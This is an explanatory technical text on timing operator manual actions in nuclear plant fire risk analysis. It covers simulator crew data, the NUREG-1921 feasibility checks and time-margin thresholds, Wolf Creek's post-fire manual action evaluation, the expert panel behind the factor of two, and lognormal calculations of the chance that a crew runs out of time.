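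The crews had a procedure, but the scenario made it hard to use. They were supposed to start feed and bleed when the water level fell below 12%. Two of the three steam generators had faulty gauges that stayed above 12% even when the generators were empty, so a crew that followed the criterion literally would have waited indefinitely. One pump was also running at too low a pressure to deliver water in time, and the crews spent time on a complicated procedure step to use it. The difficulty was in deciding to start feed and bleed, and a walk-through would have timed only the steps after that decision.

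Mistakes can also add a lot of time. At the Halden Reactor Project, a research program that runs control room simulators, five licensed US crews worked through three severe accidents with multiple malfunctions. They made 65 errors and recovered from about a fifth of them, starting each correction between 2 and 35 minutes after the error. In the running example, a 2-minute delay would raise the typical time required from 25 minutes to 27, and a 35-minute delay to 60, not counting the time needed to correct the mistake.

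These crews were working in an unfamiliar control room with procedures that sometimes fit the scenarios poorly, so their delays are likely to be longer than those in an ordinary training run. But a demonstration in which nobody makes a mistake includes no such delays. It therefore shows only how long an error-free performance takes.

### Students and simplified simulators

Licensed crews have little time to spare for experiments, and full-scale simulators are used mainly for training. Some researchers therefore use simpler simulators, which students can also operate. *Time Distribution Analysis for Task Primitives to Support Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis* (Yang, Boring and Park, 2025) analyzed data from two of these, Rancor and the Compact Nuclear Simulator. Twenty students and 20 professionals used Rancor, and 16 of each used the Compact Nuclear Simulator. The students were seniors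 and graduate students in nuclear engineering. Most of the professionals were licensed reactor operators at nuclear plants.

The researchers divided the work into small tasks, such as finding a reading, setting a value or operating a control. For an accident in which a steam generator tube ruptures, they had times for 490 tasks on Rancor and 842 on the other simulator. Students using Rancor took about 12 seconds on average to perform a physical action on the controls. An analyst could in principle combine times like these to estimate the time for a longer action, as long as it consisted of the same kinds of task.

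Yang and colleagues mainly tested which of 13 statistical distributions fitted the times, and did not report how much faster or slower the students were than the professionals. The fits are also weak evidence that the two groups behave alike. On Rancor, 9 of the 13 distributions were compatible with the times for setting a value in both groups, but each group had performed that task only 10 times. None fitted the times for finding information, which had about 80 observations per group. Small samples rarely rule out a distribution, so a large number of acceptable fits may only mean that there were few data.

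The two groups also did not perform exactly the same tasks. On the Compact Nuclear Simulator, the professionals performed 462 tasks and the students 380. Some participants carried out optional instructions, and others had to stop because the reactor had tripped. A difference in average times between the groups could therefore partly reflect which tasks they performed.

Other data suggest caution about using students to estimate how long a crew takes to notice and correct a mistake. In an experiment that Xing and colleagues describe, 48 nuclear engineering students worked without a supervisor in a mock-up of a digital control room. Students who left out an operation never recovered from the omission. Xing and colleagues suggest that the students may not have understood the accident well enough to use the cues as effectively as licensed operators would. The lack of a supervisor may also have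 contributed, since a colleague in a real control room might have noticed the omission.

Simplified simulators seem most useful for comparing simple tasks at a control panel, for instance to test whether a different display makes a reading quicker to find. Before using the times for a real crew, an analyst would need to compare them with those of licensed operators doing the same tasks on a full-scale simulator. Yang and colleagues also had each participant work alone, and they left out communication between operators, decisions without a procedure and all work in the plant. In the running example, their method could therefore inform part of the 5-minute diagnosis, but not the 20 to 35 minutes it takes to reach the valve and open it.

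## Deciding whether the action is feasible

The operators in the running example have 45 minutes to open the valve. A typical crew needs 25 minutes and the slowest needs 40, so both would finish in time. But a locked door, a missing ladder or a valve jammed by the fire could still stop them. In NUREG-1921, EPRI and NRC therefore tell analysts to check seven factors before estimating how often an action would fail.

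| Factor | The action is not feasible if |
|---|---|
| Time | It takes longer than the time available |
| Staff | It needs more people than the shift can spare |
| Cues | The fire disables every alarm and reading that would prompt it |
| Procedures and training | Operators lack either one and the analyst cannot justify the gap |
| Access | The equipment is in the burning area, or the fire blocks every route to it |
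| Tools | Operators cannot get the keys, ladders or protective gear they need |
| Working equipment | The equipment is too damaged to respond |

### One failure is enough

An action that fails any one of these checks gets no credit. A skilled crew with an excellent procedure cannot make up for a seized valve. EPRI and NRC give the example of an action that requires operators to disconnect two breakers inside the burning room. More often, though, no single factor shows that the action is infeasible, and the analyst can tell only by considering all the factors together.

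If an action is not feasible, the analyst sets its HEP to 1.0 or leaves it out of the PRA. The plant gets no credit for the action either way, but setting the HEP to 1.0 keeps the event in the model. The analyst can then lower the HEP later without rebuilding the logic, and can calculate how much the plant's risk would fall if the action became feasible.

To check staffing, the analyst compares the number of people the action needs with the number on shift who have no other duties during a fire. Every shift needs enough people, since a fire can start at any hour. Someone assigned to the fire brigade does not count on that shift, but could do the job on a shift when someone else is in the brigade. If the control room crew has to direct several teams at once, it also needs enough attention to spare.

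The check on procedures requires more judgment. Operators can do some jobs from general skill without written steps, and EPRI and NRC allow credit for these if a walk-through, a talk-through or an existing job performance measure supports it. Plants have also tested some written procedures more thoroughly than others. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC required plants to verify and validate their emergency operating procedures. Fire procedures are not among these and have not had the same scrutiny. A control room action from the plant's existing PRA has therefore already passed one feasibility review, but the analyst must still check that the fire does not change its timing or cues.

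Equipment can fail the check even if the operator reaches it. A short circuit in a control cable can drive a motor-operated valve so far past its closed position that nobody can open it by hand. If that happened in the running example, the action would be infeasible no matter how much time the crew had.

Credit is harder to justify for actions performed in breathing apparatus. The 2005 fire PRA method gave little or no credit to tasks that required a lot of activity or communication while wearing it. NUREG-1921 relaxes this a little, because some newer sets let people talk, and operators with enough time can step out of the smoke to talk and then go back. But numerous, strenuous actions in breathing apparatus should still get credit only "very rarely." The operator in the example turns a handwheel for 8 minutes. If there were smoke around the valve, an analyst might have to refuse credit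 even with time to spare.

### How delays add up

Many fires slow an action down without ruling it out. Suppose the fire blocks the usual corridor and the detour adds 6 minutes to the walk. If 45 minutes are available, the slowest crew now needs 46 and finishes one minute late, but a typical crew needs 31 and has 14 to spare.

An analyst who starts with the longer time when the result is close, as advised, would set the HEP to 1.0. That value is severe for an action that a typical crew would complete comfortably, so it would be worth timing more crews before accepting it. Operators may also be able to do the same job elsewhere. For example, EPRI and NRC mention pulling fuses instead of operating a valve locally, provided that operators confirm the alternative would work.

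If the detour added 5 minutes instead of 6, the slowest crew would need exactly the 45 minutes available. The action would then be feasible under one passage of NUREG-1921, where the time required must not exceed the time available, but not under a later one, where the time available must exceed the time required. Relying on either reading would be unwise because nobody knows these times to the minute.

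A delay under one factor can also cause the action to fail on time. The following invented delays each affect the typical crew after it acknowledges the cue:

| Effect of the fire | Factor | Added time (min) | Running total (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 25 |
| A false reading that the crew has to check | Cues | 5 | 30 |
| The operator has to finish another job first | Staff | 4 | 34 |
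| The usual corridor is blocked | Access | 6 | 40 |
| The operator has to put on breathing apparatus | Tools | 4 | 44 |
| An electric lock loses power and the operator fetches a key | Access | 2 | 46 |

No single delay would raise this crew's time above 31 minutes, but all five together raise it to 46. An analyst who treated the factors as separate yes-or-no questions could pass the action on every one and miss that it no longer fits in the time available. The 46-minute estimate may be too low, because walking a detour probably takes longer in breathing apparatus than without it.

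### Why the verdict can change

The first feasibility check comes early in a fire PRA, when the analyst may still assume that the whole room burns. That assumption rules out any action inside the room, so an HEP of 1.0 may mean only that nobody has yet studied the fire in detail.

EPRI and NRC treat feasibility as something to reassess throughout a fire PRA because better information comes slowly. Tracing instrument cables and working out how they could fail often determines the schedule of the whole study, and detailed fire modeling usually lags behind the rest of the model. Until both are available, the analyst has to make assumptions, for example that a control room has so many pressure gauges that few fires would disable them all.

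In the running example, a fire model might show that the brigade puts the fire out before the operator sets off for the valve. EPRI and NRC allow credit for walking through a fire area once the fire is out, unless the damage prevents it. The detour would then be unnecessary, and the slowest crew's time would return to 40 minutes.

New information can also change the result from feasible to infeasible. Suppose smoke takes 6 minutes longer to reach the detectors in the model than the analyst assumed. The operators would then acknowledge the cue at minute 21 instead of minute 15, which leaves 39 minutes, and the slowest crew would be too late even without a detour.

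Analysts probably have more reason to revisit actions they judged infeasible than those they judged feasible, because each infeasible action raises the plant's calculated risk. EPRI and NRC acknowledge that there will always be cases where an analyst with enough information could argue that an apparently infeasible action is feasible, or the reverse. A reviewer should check that the analyst has looked for both kinds of case. Some fire HRAs put the feasibility assessment in a separate section, which makes this check easier.

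### The Wolf Creek evaluation

In 2005, NRC inspectors found that the Wolf Creek nuclear plant in Kansas relied on manual actions where the fire rules called for barriers or separation. The company that runs the plant, Wolf Creek Nuclear Operating Corporation, replied that its license allowed "diverse means" of reaching safe shutdown, but the NRC disagreed. The company then rerouted some cables, moved instruments and added fire barriers. It also used thermal-hydraulic calculations to identify actions that the plant did not need. It asked the NRC to let it use manual actions instead of separating certain circuits, and the NRC approved the request in December 2010.

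Wolf Creek Nuclear Operating Corporation's *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions* (2014) evaluates the actions for fires in eight areas. It follows NUREG-1852, so it gives verdicts instead of HEPs. The timelines start when the fire starts and assume that the equipment malfunctions at that moment, so what the company calls "available time" is the system time window (Tsw). In the table below, the delay (Tdelay) ends when the fire has been detected and, where necessary, a person has confirmed it. The time required is 7 minutes for diagnosis plus the time to carry out the action. All figures are in minutes.

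| Location of the fire | Tsw | Tdelay | Time available | Time required | Allowance for uncertainty | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary building corridor | 200 | 4 | 196 | 7 + 27 = 34 | 26 | 136 |
| Lower cable spreading room | 50 | 1 | 49 | 7 + 21 = 28 | 13 | 8 |
| Upper cable spreading room | 60 | 1 | 59 | 7 + 6 = 13 | 7 | 39 |
| Cable chase behind the control room | 60 | 14 | 46 | 7 + 6 = 13 | 7 | 26 |

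The company judged all of these actions feasible and reliable. The allowance covers things that could slow an operator down, such as electronic doors that have lost power and differences in strength between operators.

The last two fires call for the same action. Either could start a pump that sprays water into the containment building and drains the refueling water storage tank. An operator stops the pump by opening a breaker, which takes 6 minutes, including 2 to put on electrical protective gear. The margins differ only because the fires take different amounts of time to detect and confirm. The upper cable spreading room has detectors throughout, and the first should respond within a minute. The cable chase is a shaft 12 feet square and about 25 feet high with a single detector, which could take 9 minutes to respond to a small fire. Someone then has to confirm the fire in person, which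 may take another 5 minutes. Adding a second detector in the cable chase might therefore save more time than speeding up the operator's work.

The lower cable spreading room has the tightest timeline. A fire there could start a containment spray pump and also leave valves open that let coolant out of the reactor system or reduce its pressure. One operator has to deal with both problems:

- 6 minutes to open the breaker for the spray pump
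- 3 minutes to return to the control room
- 9 minutes to get a ladder and close an air valve about 10 feet above the floor
- 3 minutes for the other valves to close once they have lost their air supply

The crew has 60 minutes to stop the pump but only 50 to close the valves. The company assumes that the operator does the less urgent job first, which makes the test harder to pass.

The corridor fire leaves much more time. It could affect three steam relief valves, and the company allows 9 minutes to deal with each. Over half of the 26-minute allowance is for walking back to the control room three times, in case the fire disables the radios and the public address system. The company also calculated that the plant could stay in a safe condition without anyone operating the valves, so this action is an additional precaution.

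The evaluation also covers the other factors. On each shift, one operator is responsible for these actions and has no control room, fire brigade, security or emergency planning duties. The operator carries a radio, a flashlight, wire cutters and a master key. For each fire area, the fire procedure lists the equipment that may malfunction and the instruments the crew can still trust.

### How far the Wolf Creek verdicts can be trusted

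The weakest figure in the timelines is probably the 7 minutes for diagnosis. The company estimated it from the structure of the procedure and from watching crews during fire drills, and used it for all eight areas. A fire in the lower cable spreading room leaves up to 15 minutes for diagnosis with the full allowance for uncertainty, and 28 without it.

The crew at H.B. Robinson took about 39 minutes to recognize that a valve had closed and reopen it. If diagnosis took 39 minutes at Wolf Creek, the operator would finish the work for the lower cable spreading room at minute 61, which is 11 minutes too late. For a fire in the cable chase, the operator would open the breaker at minute 59, with one minute left and none of the allowance covered. The other two actions in the table would still pass with their full allowances. Robinson was a different plant with a different accident, and Wolf Creek's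 procedure directs operators to the equipment at risk, so 39 minutes is probably too pessimistic. But the comparison shows that the verdict for the lower cable spreading room depends heavily on the diagnosis time, which the company estimated instead of measuring.

Wolf Creek Nuclear Operating Corporation also defines feasibility generously, counting an action as feasible if at least one timed demonstration fits within the available time. It then tests reliability separately by checking whether the action still fits after adding the allowance. Under the company's definition of feasibility, opening the valve in the running example would still be feasible after the 6-minute detour, because a typical crew could reach and open it in time. An analyst who used the slowest crew's time would conclude from the same evidence that the action is infeasible, so readers need to know which standard the analyst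 used.

### When the crew has to leave the control room

In the cases discussed so far, the control room remains usable. Wolf Creek analyzes a fire in the control room separately, and has an auxiliary shutdown panel and an evacuation procedure for it. EPRI and NRC also treat control room abandonment as a special case, which the 2020 supplement to NUREG-1921 covers.

The decision to leave uses up time that the crew needs for later actions. Suppose the crew in the running example has to leave before it has diagnosed the problem with the valve. It takes 10 minutes to reach the shutdown panel and transfer control there. Diagnosis then takes 5 minutes, and opening the valve takes 20 minutes for a typical crew or 35 for the slowest. The sequence therefore takes a typical crew 35 minutes from the decision to leave, or the slowest crew 50, and the deadline is still minute 60.

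| Crew decides to leave at | Typical crew opens the valve at | Slowest crew opens the valve at |
|---|---|---|
| Minute 10 | Minute 45 | Minute 60 |
| Minute 15 | Minute 50 | Minute 65 |
| Minute 25 | Minute 60 | Minute 75 |
| Minute 30 | Minute 65 | Minute 80 |

If a fire model shows that the room becomes unbearably hot at minute 30, this is only the latest time at which people could leave. If the crew waits until then, it will be too late even if it works at a typical pace.

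Crews may have good reasons to delay leaving the control room. It usually has more instruments and controls than the backup panel, and the supervisor may hope that the brigade will soon put the fire out. An analyst who assumes that the crew leaves as soon as it loses control could credit actions that a more reluctant crew would start too late. A clear criterion in the procedure would make it easier to predict when the crew will leave, especially if the crew practiced using it.

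Leaving the control room also makes some other checks harder to pass. The analyst can no longer rely on cues that appear only there, and anyone needed at the shutdown panel is not free to go to the valve. One solution would be to send someone to the valve before the rest of the crew leaves. In the example, this could save up to 10 minutes, but only if the crew already knew that the valve needed opening or the procedure called for opening it as a precaution.

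A fire elsewhere can affect the control room too. At Wolf Creek, the door to the cable chase opens into the equipment area behind the control room, where the operator reports for instructions, and firefighters may let smoke in when they open it. Wolf Creek Nuclear Operating Corporation concluded that this would not delay the operator, because the chase is small and the brigade would open the door carefully. This seems plausible, but it relies on firefighters behaving as expected, and the timed demonstrations did not test it.

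### Demonstrations and the case for barriers

At Wolf Creek, several operators walked through each action while someone timed them. They simulated the work at the equipment and followed the safety requirements as far as practical. Such exercises can reveal problems that are easy to overlook on paper, such as the need for a ladder. Plants that switch to the NFPA 805 standard must also run field demonstrations and periodic drills that simulate the conditions "to the extent practical," as EPRI and NRC put it.

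A plant cannot fill its corridors with smoke to test how operators cope, so Wolf Creek assessed smoke mainly by studying the building's ventilation, doors and fire barriers. It allowed a few extra minutes for other difficulties. It had better evidence on heat near the steam relief valves, because operators had previously isolated a valve there while standing closer to the discharge pipe, and for longer, than they would need to in a fire. The demonstrations provide little direct evidence about most other effects of a real fire.

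The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), a group critical of nuclear power, had a more basic objection. It called the NRC's 2005 proposal to add manual actions to Appendix R a "Trojan Horse" and argued that plants could use operators in place of physical fire protection that did not work or did not comply with the rules. In its view, this would undermine defense in depth and make it harder for the NRC to act against plants that had not complied.

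Defense in depth in fire protection has three aims: to prevent fires, to quickly put out those that start, and to protect equipment so that a fire that keeps burning cannot prevent a safe shutdown. Wolf Creek Nuclear Operating Corporation concedes that the third aim "is not directly satisfied" where its plant lacks the required separation, and it relies on manual actions to compensate. Its reasons include cable trays too crowded to wrap in fire-resistant material and the cost of rerouting cables. But NIRS was right that people would be replacing physical protection.

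Whether a manual action can acceptably replace physical protection depends partly on how well that protection works. In the auxiliary building corridor, Wolf Creek had wrapped most of the cables for two of the three steam relief valves in Thermo-Lag. The company no longer counts this material as a fire barrier, because later tests showed that it would need upgrading to qualify for a one-hour rating. So a barrier can also be weaker than the safety analysis assumes. Still, a sound barrier works even if nobody notices the fire, whereas a manual action fails if the crew misses the cue, misreads the situation or arrives late.

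The NRC shared some of this concern and acknowledged in 2003 that relying on operators instead of barriers can raise risk. According to Wolf Creek Nuclear Operating Corporation's description of a 2008 NRC paper, a plant needs prior approval to use manual actions in place of protection for the equipment it relies on to reach and hold hot shutdown, but not for other equipment whose malfunction might interfere with the shutdown.

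Wolf Creek places the malfunctions in all eight of its fire areas in the second category. It can add or change actions in that category without asking the NRC if its own analysis finds them feasible and reliable. NIRS's objection is strongest here, because the company that benefits from a favorable verdict also makes it. NRC inspectors provide only a limited check. Under the procedure that EPRI and NRC describe, they visit every three years and select three to five fire areas or zones from the whole plant, so one inspection would not cover all eight.

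## How much spare time is enough

The slowest crew in the running example opens the valve at minute 55, five minutes before core damage begins. The action is feasible, but a jammed door or a dead radio could easily use up those five minutes.

In NUREG-1852, the NRC uses spare time to account for possible delays instead of modeling each one separately. The spare time has to cover whatever the drill left out, as well as differences in people's strength, tolerance for a breathing mask, and reactions to real time pressure. It is difficult to decide how many minutes this requires.

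### Three ways to state the margin

The time margin is a percentage of the time required, but the wording in NUREG-1921 is not always consistent with this. In an appendix, EPRI and NRC describe the margin as "the ratio between the available time and the time required" and, in the same sentence, as essentially the extra time available. These are different quantities. With 45 minutes available, the running example gives:

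| Measure | Typical crew (25 min) | Slowest crew (40 min) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference, Tavail − Treqd | 20 min | 5 min |
| Ratio, Tavail / Treqd | 1.8 | 1.125 |
| Time margin, (Tavail − Treqd) / Treqd | 80% | 12.5% |

A "factor of 2" means that the time available is twice the time required, which is a time margin of 100%. The typical crew needs 25 minutes, so it would have 50 available. EPRI and NRC also write of "a factor of 2 additional time," by which they mean another 25 minutes, though a reader could read it as another 50.

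The percentage also depends on when the clock starts. If the analyst counts from the alarm at minute 12, as in NUREG-1852, the typical crew still has 20 minutes to spare, but its margin is 71% instead of 80%. An analyst who takes a threshold from one guide and the times from another could therefore get the wrong result.

### Where the factor of two came from

In the December 2004 version of DG-1136, the draft guide to its proposed rule on manual actions, the NRC stated that a time margin factor of approximately 2 would give "a high confidence of a low probability of failure." In a footnote, it called this factor a consensus minimum and allowed for a higher one if a plant's demonstration fell short of the guidance.

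By February 2005 the wording had become a factor of "at least 2." For example, an action that typically took just under 15 minutes needed 30 minutes available. The NRC also raised the possibility of using a range, perhaps from 2 to 4, so that a job for several operators could have a larger margin than a job for one.

The NRC looked for data to support a specific time margin and found none it could use. An existing industry standard set response times for operators, but the NRC considered its data too broad, probably too conservative for most of these actions, and lacking a clear technical basis. It therefore consulted six experts, who met for two days in April 2004 and two more in May. Five worked for the NRC and the sixth was an independent contractor. Together they had experience in inspection, plant operation, risk analysis, fire and human factors.

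The experts worked through four invented cases. For each one, they started with the time a crew had supposedly needed in a demonstration and estimated how much longer the crew might need in a real fire. For the first case, they wrote down their estimates privately, discussed them and then revised them. They had little time for the second case and did not revise those estimates.

| Case | Assumed time in the demonstration | Experts' total as a multiple of that time |
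|---|---|---|
| Pull fuses before the fire can open relief valves | 9 min | 2 to 3 after discussion |
| Pull fuses after the relief valves have opened | 4.5 min | 2.1 to 6.6 |
| Switch to another cooling train, using two operators | 24 min | 1.25 to about 2 |
| The same switch, after the fire has closed three valves | 32 min | 1.4 to 1.9 |

The panel agreed on a factor of at least 2 for all manual actions outside the control room. This factor included some time for correcting mistakes. The experts considered a larger margin for complex actions but decided against it, partly because a multiplier already gives longer jobs more spare minutes.

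### How strong the panel's evidence is

The experts' agreement looks less impressive given how much their first estimates differed. For the 9-minute job, one expert initially added 1 minute and another added 30. After the discussion, the additions ranged from 9 to 18 minutes, and four of the six were 9 or 10. The discussion may have corrected oversights, since some experts had left out relevant delays and others had included irrelevant ones. But they may also have been swayed by each other's numbers. The NRC acknowledges that such panels can lose minority views and give a dominant member too much influence.

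The same case also shows that an action can meet the factor of 2 without leaving enough time for the delays that some experts would allow for. The panel assumed that 20 minutes were available. Twice the demonstrated time is 18 minutes, so the NRC's summary concludes that the action would be reliable. But two of the experts, a third of the panel, had revised totals of 21 and 27 minutes, both longer than the time available.

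For the last case, the NRC reports that the experts increased the time by roughly 50 to 100%, but its own figures give 35 to 86% (11.2 to 27.5 minutes added to a 32-minute job). A factor of 2 covers all of these estimates and nearly all of those for the third case, but few of those for the two short jobs.

The multiples may be lower partly because the panel changed its assumptions. By the last case, the experts expected the plant to account for variations in the fire when it calculated the time available. They also expected a demanding demonstration, in which operators wore breathing apparatus if they might need it and started from distant parts of the plant. The factor of 2 is meant to cover only what the calculation and demonstration do not, so applying it to an easy walk-through would leave much of the risk uncovered.

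The panel also had some indirect evidence that jobs take longer than people expect. In an extreme case, a complex job estimated at 30 minutes took nearly 90 in a fairly realistic demonstration. An older handbook on human reliability warned that actual times could easily be double the estimates. But as the NRC recognized, these comparisons are between estimates and demonstrations. There was no such evidence for the difference between a demonstration and a real fire, which the margin has to cover.

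The Nuclear Energy Institute came closer to a rule when it told analysts not to dismiss a fire scenario as unimportant if less than an hour was available and the operators' actions would take more than half of the available time. This is a factor of 2 between the time available and the time needed, but only as a reason to study the scenario further. The running example would qualify, since the actions take 25 of the 45 minutes available, or 56%.

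### What NUREG-1852 asks for

The NRC withdrew the proposed rule in 2006 and did not keep the fixed factor as a requirement. The final text of NUREG-1852 states that including the panel's work "is not meant to imply that a factor of 2 should always be shown." The panel's report is in an appendix to illustrate how to think about delays.

According to the main text, a plant should show that a feasible action is also reliable by accounting for differences between people and for whatever the demonstration left out. It can either use an action time long enough to cover these uncertainties or add minutes for each one that applies.

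The choice of method can determine whether an action passes. The Wolf Creek plant added minutes, and for a fire in the lower cable spreading room, the company judged the 28-minute action reliable after allowing 13 minutes for uncertainty. The action would have failed under a factor of 2, because it would have needed 56 minutes and only 49 were available. The other three actions described earlier would have passed under a factor of 2, with margins above 250%.

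Adding minutes for each delay lets a reviewer question every item. A reviewer who doubts that 13 minutes is enough can ask which delays it includes. But the plant chooses the items and can easily overlook a delay. A multiplier gives some protection against this, but it is too strict in some cases and too lenient in others.

The plant may also have spare time that does not appear in the margin. If the engineers assumed that the fire disables everything in the room immediately, the true deadline is probably later than the calculated one. The NRC lets a plant argue that this pessimism makes up for an insufficient margin, but the plant has to explain why. Suppose a more realistic calculation moved core damage in the running example from minute 60 to minute 70. The crew would then have 55 minutes, and its margin would rise from 80% to 120%. The plant could not then also cite the original pessimism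 as a reason to accept a smaller margin.

The NRC expects more analysis when less time is available. If the crew has several hours for a simple job that the fire does not impede, a short justification should be enough. If the crew has a few tens of minutes at most and the job is complicated, the reviewer needs much stronger evidence. The NRC concedes that a yes-or-no review may not be able to settle some of these cases.

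### How NUREG-1921 uses the factor

NUREG-1921 brought the factor of 2 back as a working rule for scoping, which is meant to give less pessimistic HEPs than screening.

Screening is very coarse. If an action is new to the fire PRA, or if fire conditions significantly change an existing one, the analyst assigns an HEP of either 1.0 or 0.1. In the first section's hypothetical example, a fire disables the valve once in 1,000 years, so even with the lower HEP, this sequence would lead to core damage once in 10,000 years. If that matters to the plant's total risk, the analyst moves on to scoping or detailed analysis.

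In scoping, the analyst answers a series of questions and follows the answers through a flowchart to an HEP. There are separate flowcharts for actions in the control room, actions elsewhere in the plant, shutdown from outside the control room, and mistakes caused by false instrument readings. An action elsewhere in the plant raises questions about whether the fire is close to the equipment and whether the operator can get there. The time margin affects the result in two main ways:

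- In general, an action needs a margin of at least 100% to get the best HEP available for its conditions.
- An action with a margin below 50% gets no credit, so its HEP is 1.0.

EPRI and NRC take the 100% figure from the 2004 panel. They also apply it to actions inside the control room, though they acknowledge that the panel considered only manual actions outside it. They argue that because scoping leaves out some conditions that affect performance, it should be slightly more conservative than a detailed analysis. This justifies a cautious margin, but it does not show that 100% is the right margin for pressing a button in the control room.

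Scoping is also unsuitable for some actions, even when the time margin is large. Some fire procedures have operators cut power to whole sections of the electrical system to clear faults, then restore it. EPRI and NRC recommend against using the flowcharts for these procedures because so much depends on how the crew coordinates, so the analyst has to use a detailed method instead.

### One minute across the line

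With 45 minutes available, the running example can fall on either side of both thresholds:

| Time required | Spare time | Time margin | Result on time alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 min | 22.5 min | 100% | Eligible for the best HEP |
| 25 min (typical crew) | 20 min | 80% | May get credit, but not the best HEP |
| 30 min | 15 min | 50% | May get credit, but not the best HEP |
| 31 min | 14 min | 45% | HEP of 1.0 |
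| 40 min (slowest crew) | 5 min | 12.5% | HEP of 1.0 |

A typical crew could lose 5 minutes on the way to the valve and still get credit. With the 6-minute detour from the previous section, the same crew would get none, even though it would finish with 14 minutes to spare. If the cue came late and the operators acknowledged it 10 minutes later, the margin would fall to 40%, which is also too low for credit. A typical crew would get credit only if it acknowledged the cue by minute 22.5.

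The effect on the calculated risk can be large. Suppose the flowchart gives an HEP of 0.05 (an invented figure) at a margin of 50%. One more minute would raise the HEP to 1.0 and make the core-damage frequency from this sequence 20 times higher, although the crew's real chances would not change that abruptly.

EPRI and NRC acknowledge the problem and say it is common in methods with yes-or-no decision points. When the margin is close to 50%, they advise a sensitivity study, in which the analyst repeats the risk calculation with different HEPs. If an HEP of 1.0 barely changes the plant's total risk, there is little reason to refine it. If the total changes a lot, the action needs a detailed analysis, which may include estimating the probability that time runs out.

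The choice of crew matters more than the exact threshold. According to EPRI and NRC, the feasibility assessment closely approximates the time an average crew needs, and the margin allows for slower crews. On this reasoning, the relevant margin for the running example is 80%. Calculating a margin for the slowest crew counts some of the same variation twice. That crew would need the entire system time window of 60 minutes to reach even a 50% margin.

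But EPRI and NRC also advise starting with conservative response times when crews may differ a lot, which gives an HEP of 1.0 here. That seems acceptable as a first result but too harsh as a final one. An analyst can better judge the 80% by what the 20 spare minutes have to cover. The slowest crew needs 15 of them just to make up for its slower work, which leaves 5 minutes for smoke, a detour or a mistake. The action therefore deserves some credit, though an analyst would have trouble defending a very low HEP.

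Even a 100% margin would not cover every error, because spare time helps only if the crew notices the error soon enough to correct it. The margin would give a typical crew 25 spare minutes, but crews in the Halden experiment, who faced harder conditions than usual, took up to 35 minutes to begin correcting their errors.

### Why a percentage suits some tasks better than others

The same percentage margin protects a short task much less than a long one against a fixed delay. In the table below, each task starts with a margin of 100% and then loses one minute of spare time, either because the cue comes later or because the task takes longer.

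| Time required | Time available | Margin if the cue comes 1 min later | Margin if the task takes 1 min longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 min | 4 min | 50% | 33% |
| 25 min | 50 min | 96% | 92% |
| 60 min | 120 min | 98% | 97% |

Losing a minute during the task reduces the margin more than losing it before the task starts, because it also increases the time required. For the 2-minute task, the lost minute removes all credit in scoping. The 60-minute task is barely affected. Its operator could spend 10 minutes finding a key and still have a margin of 71%.

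A margin set as a percentage of the task time suits delays that grow with the task, as when a bulky suit slows down every movement. But it gives short tasks too little protection against fixed delays, such as fetching a key, which takes the same number of minutes however long the task is.

The panel's estimates suggest that fixed delays are important. After their discussion, the experts added 9 to 18 minutes for the 9-minute job and 11.2 to 27.5 minutes for the 32-minute job. The second job took more than three times as long, but the experts added far less than three times as many minutes. This is only a hint, because the cases differed in other ways and the panel assumed better demonstrations for the longer job. Still, it counts against a rule that would give the longer job 32 spare minutes and the shorter one only 9.

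When EPRI and NRC tested a draft of the scoping flowcharts, an engineer at one plant suggested that a 100% margin might be inappropriate for longer actions. The flowcharts had produced higher HEPs for that plant than its existing PRA for events other than fires, and the margin requirement may have contributed. A comment during testing also led the project team to add branches for events that leave little time.

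The NRC's February 2005 draft of DG-1136 had suggested that if a demonstration took less than 5 minutes, a plant might have to add a minimum amount of time, such as 10 minutes, instead of doubling the result. This would protect short tasks much better, but the cutoff would create another abrupt change in the requirement. A 4-minute task would need 14 minutes available, while a 6-minute task would need only 12. Requiring every task to have spare time equal to its length or 10 minutes, whichever is greater, would avoid this. The running example would still need 25 spare minutes under that rule.

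However, a 10-minute minimum could not apply to every action. One of the actions that EPRI and NRC used to test their method was stopping a reactor vessel from overfilling, which operators must do from the control room within 3 minutes. Under a 10-minute minimum, this action could never get credit, however quickly the operators reacted. A 100% margin would require them to finish within 90 seconds, leaving another 90 seconds to spare. That may be enough for a practiced response to a clear alarm, since nobody has to walk anywhere or fetch a key, but operators would need more time if they first had to work out whether the water level reading was false.

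## Calculating the chance of running out of time

A typical crew in the running example has 20 minutes to spare, a time margin of 80%. Whether that is enough depends on how much completion times vary between crews. If nearly all crews finish within a few minutes of the typical time, 20 minutes is generous. If some take twice as long as others, several crews in a hundred will run out of time.

A detailed analysis can replace the margin with the time-insufficiency probability (Pt), the probability that the time required exceeds the time available. Two common methods in nuclear HRA are EPRI's HCR/ORE, which covers only the diagnosis, and the NRC's IDHEAS-ECA, which covers the whole action.

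Both usually describe crews' times with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. It has no negative times and has a long tail of slow crews. Its two parameters are the median and the log standard deviation, which measures the spread. With a median of 25 minutes, one crew in 20 takes longer than 41 minutes if the log standard deviation is 0.3, and longer than 57 minutes if it is 0.5.

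### Timing the diagnosis with HCR/ORE

The name combines EPRI's Human Cognitive Reliability model with its Operator Reliability Experiments, which recorded how long crews took to respond to accidents in training simulators. HCR/ORE is one of the existing methods that EPRI and NRC adapted for fires. The analyst subtracts the execution time from the time available to find the window for diagnosis, then calculates the chance that the crew is still undecided when the window closes:

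P = 1 − Φ[ln(Tw / T½) / σ]

Here Tw is the window, T½ is the median diagnosis time and σ is the log standard deviation. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which any spreadsheet can calculate.

In the running example, the median diagnosis time is 5 minutes. If opening the valve takes 20 minutes, the window is 45 − 20 = 25 minutes. If it takes 35 minutes, the window is 45 − 35 = 10 minutes.

| σ | Chance of late diagnosis, 25-minute window | Chance of late diagnosis, 10-minute window |
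|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 5 in a billion | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.0006 | 0.08 |
| 1.09 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

The spread parameter comes from the experiments. Analysts with too few simulator runs can use a value that EPRI derived for their type of reactor and cue. The first and last rows of the table roughly bracket what others have since found in the same data. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, derived 0.28 as a general value, while 1.09 corresponds to the widest spread that Chang of the NRC reports.

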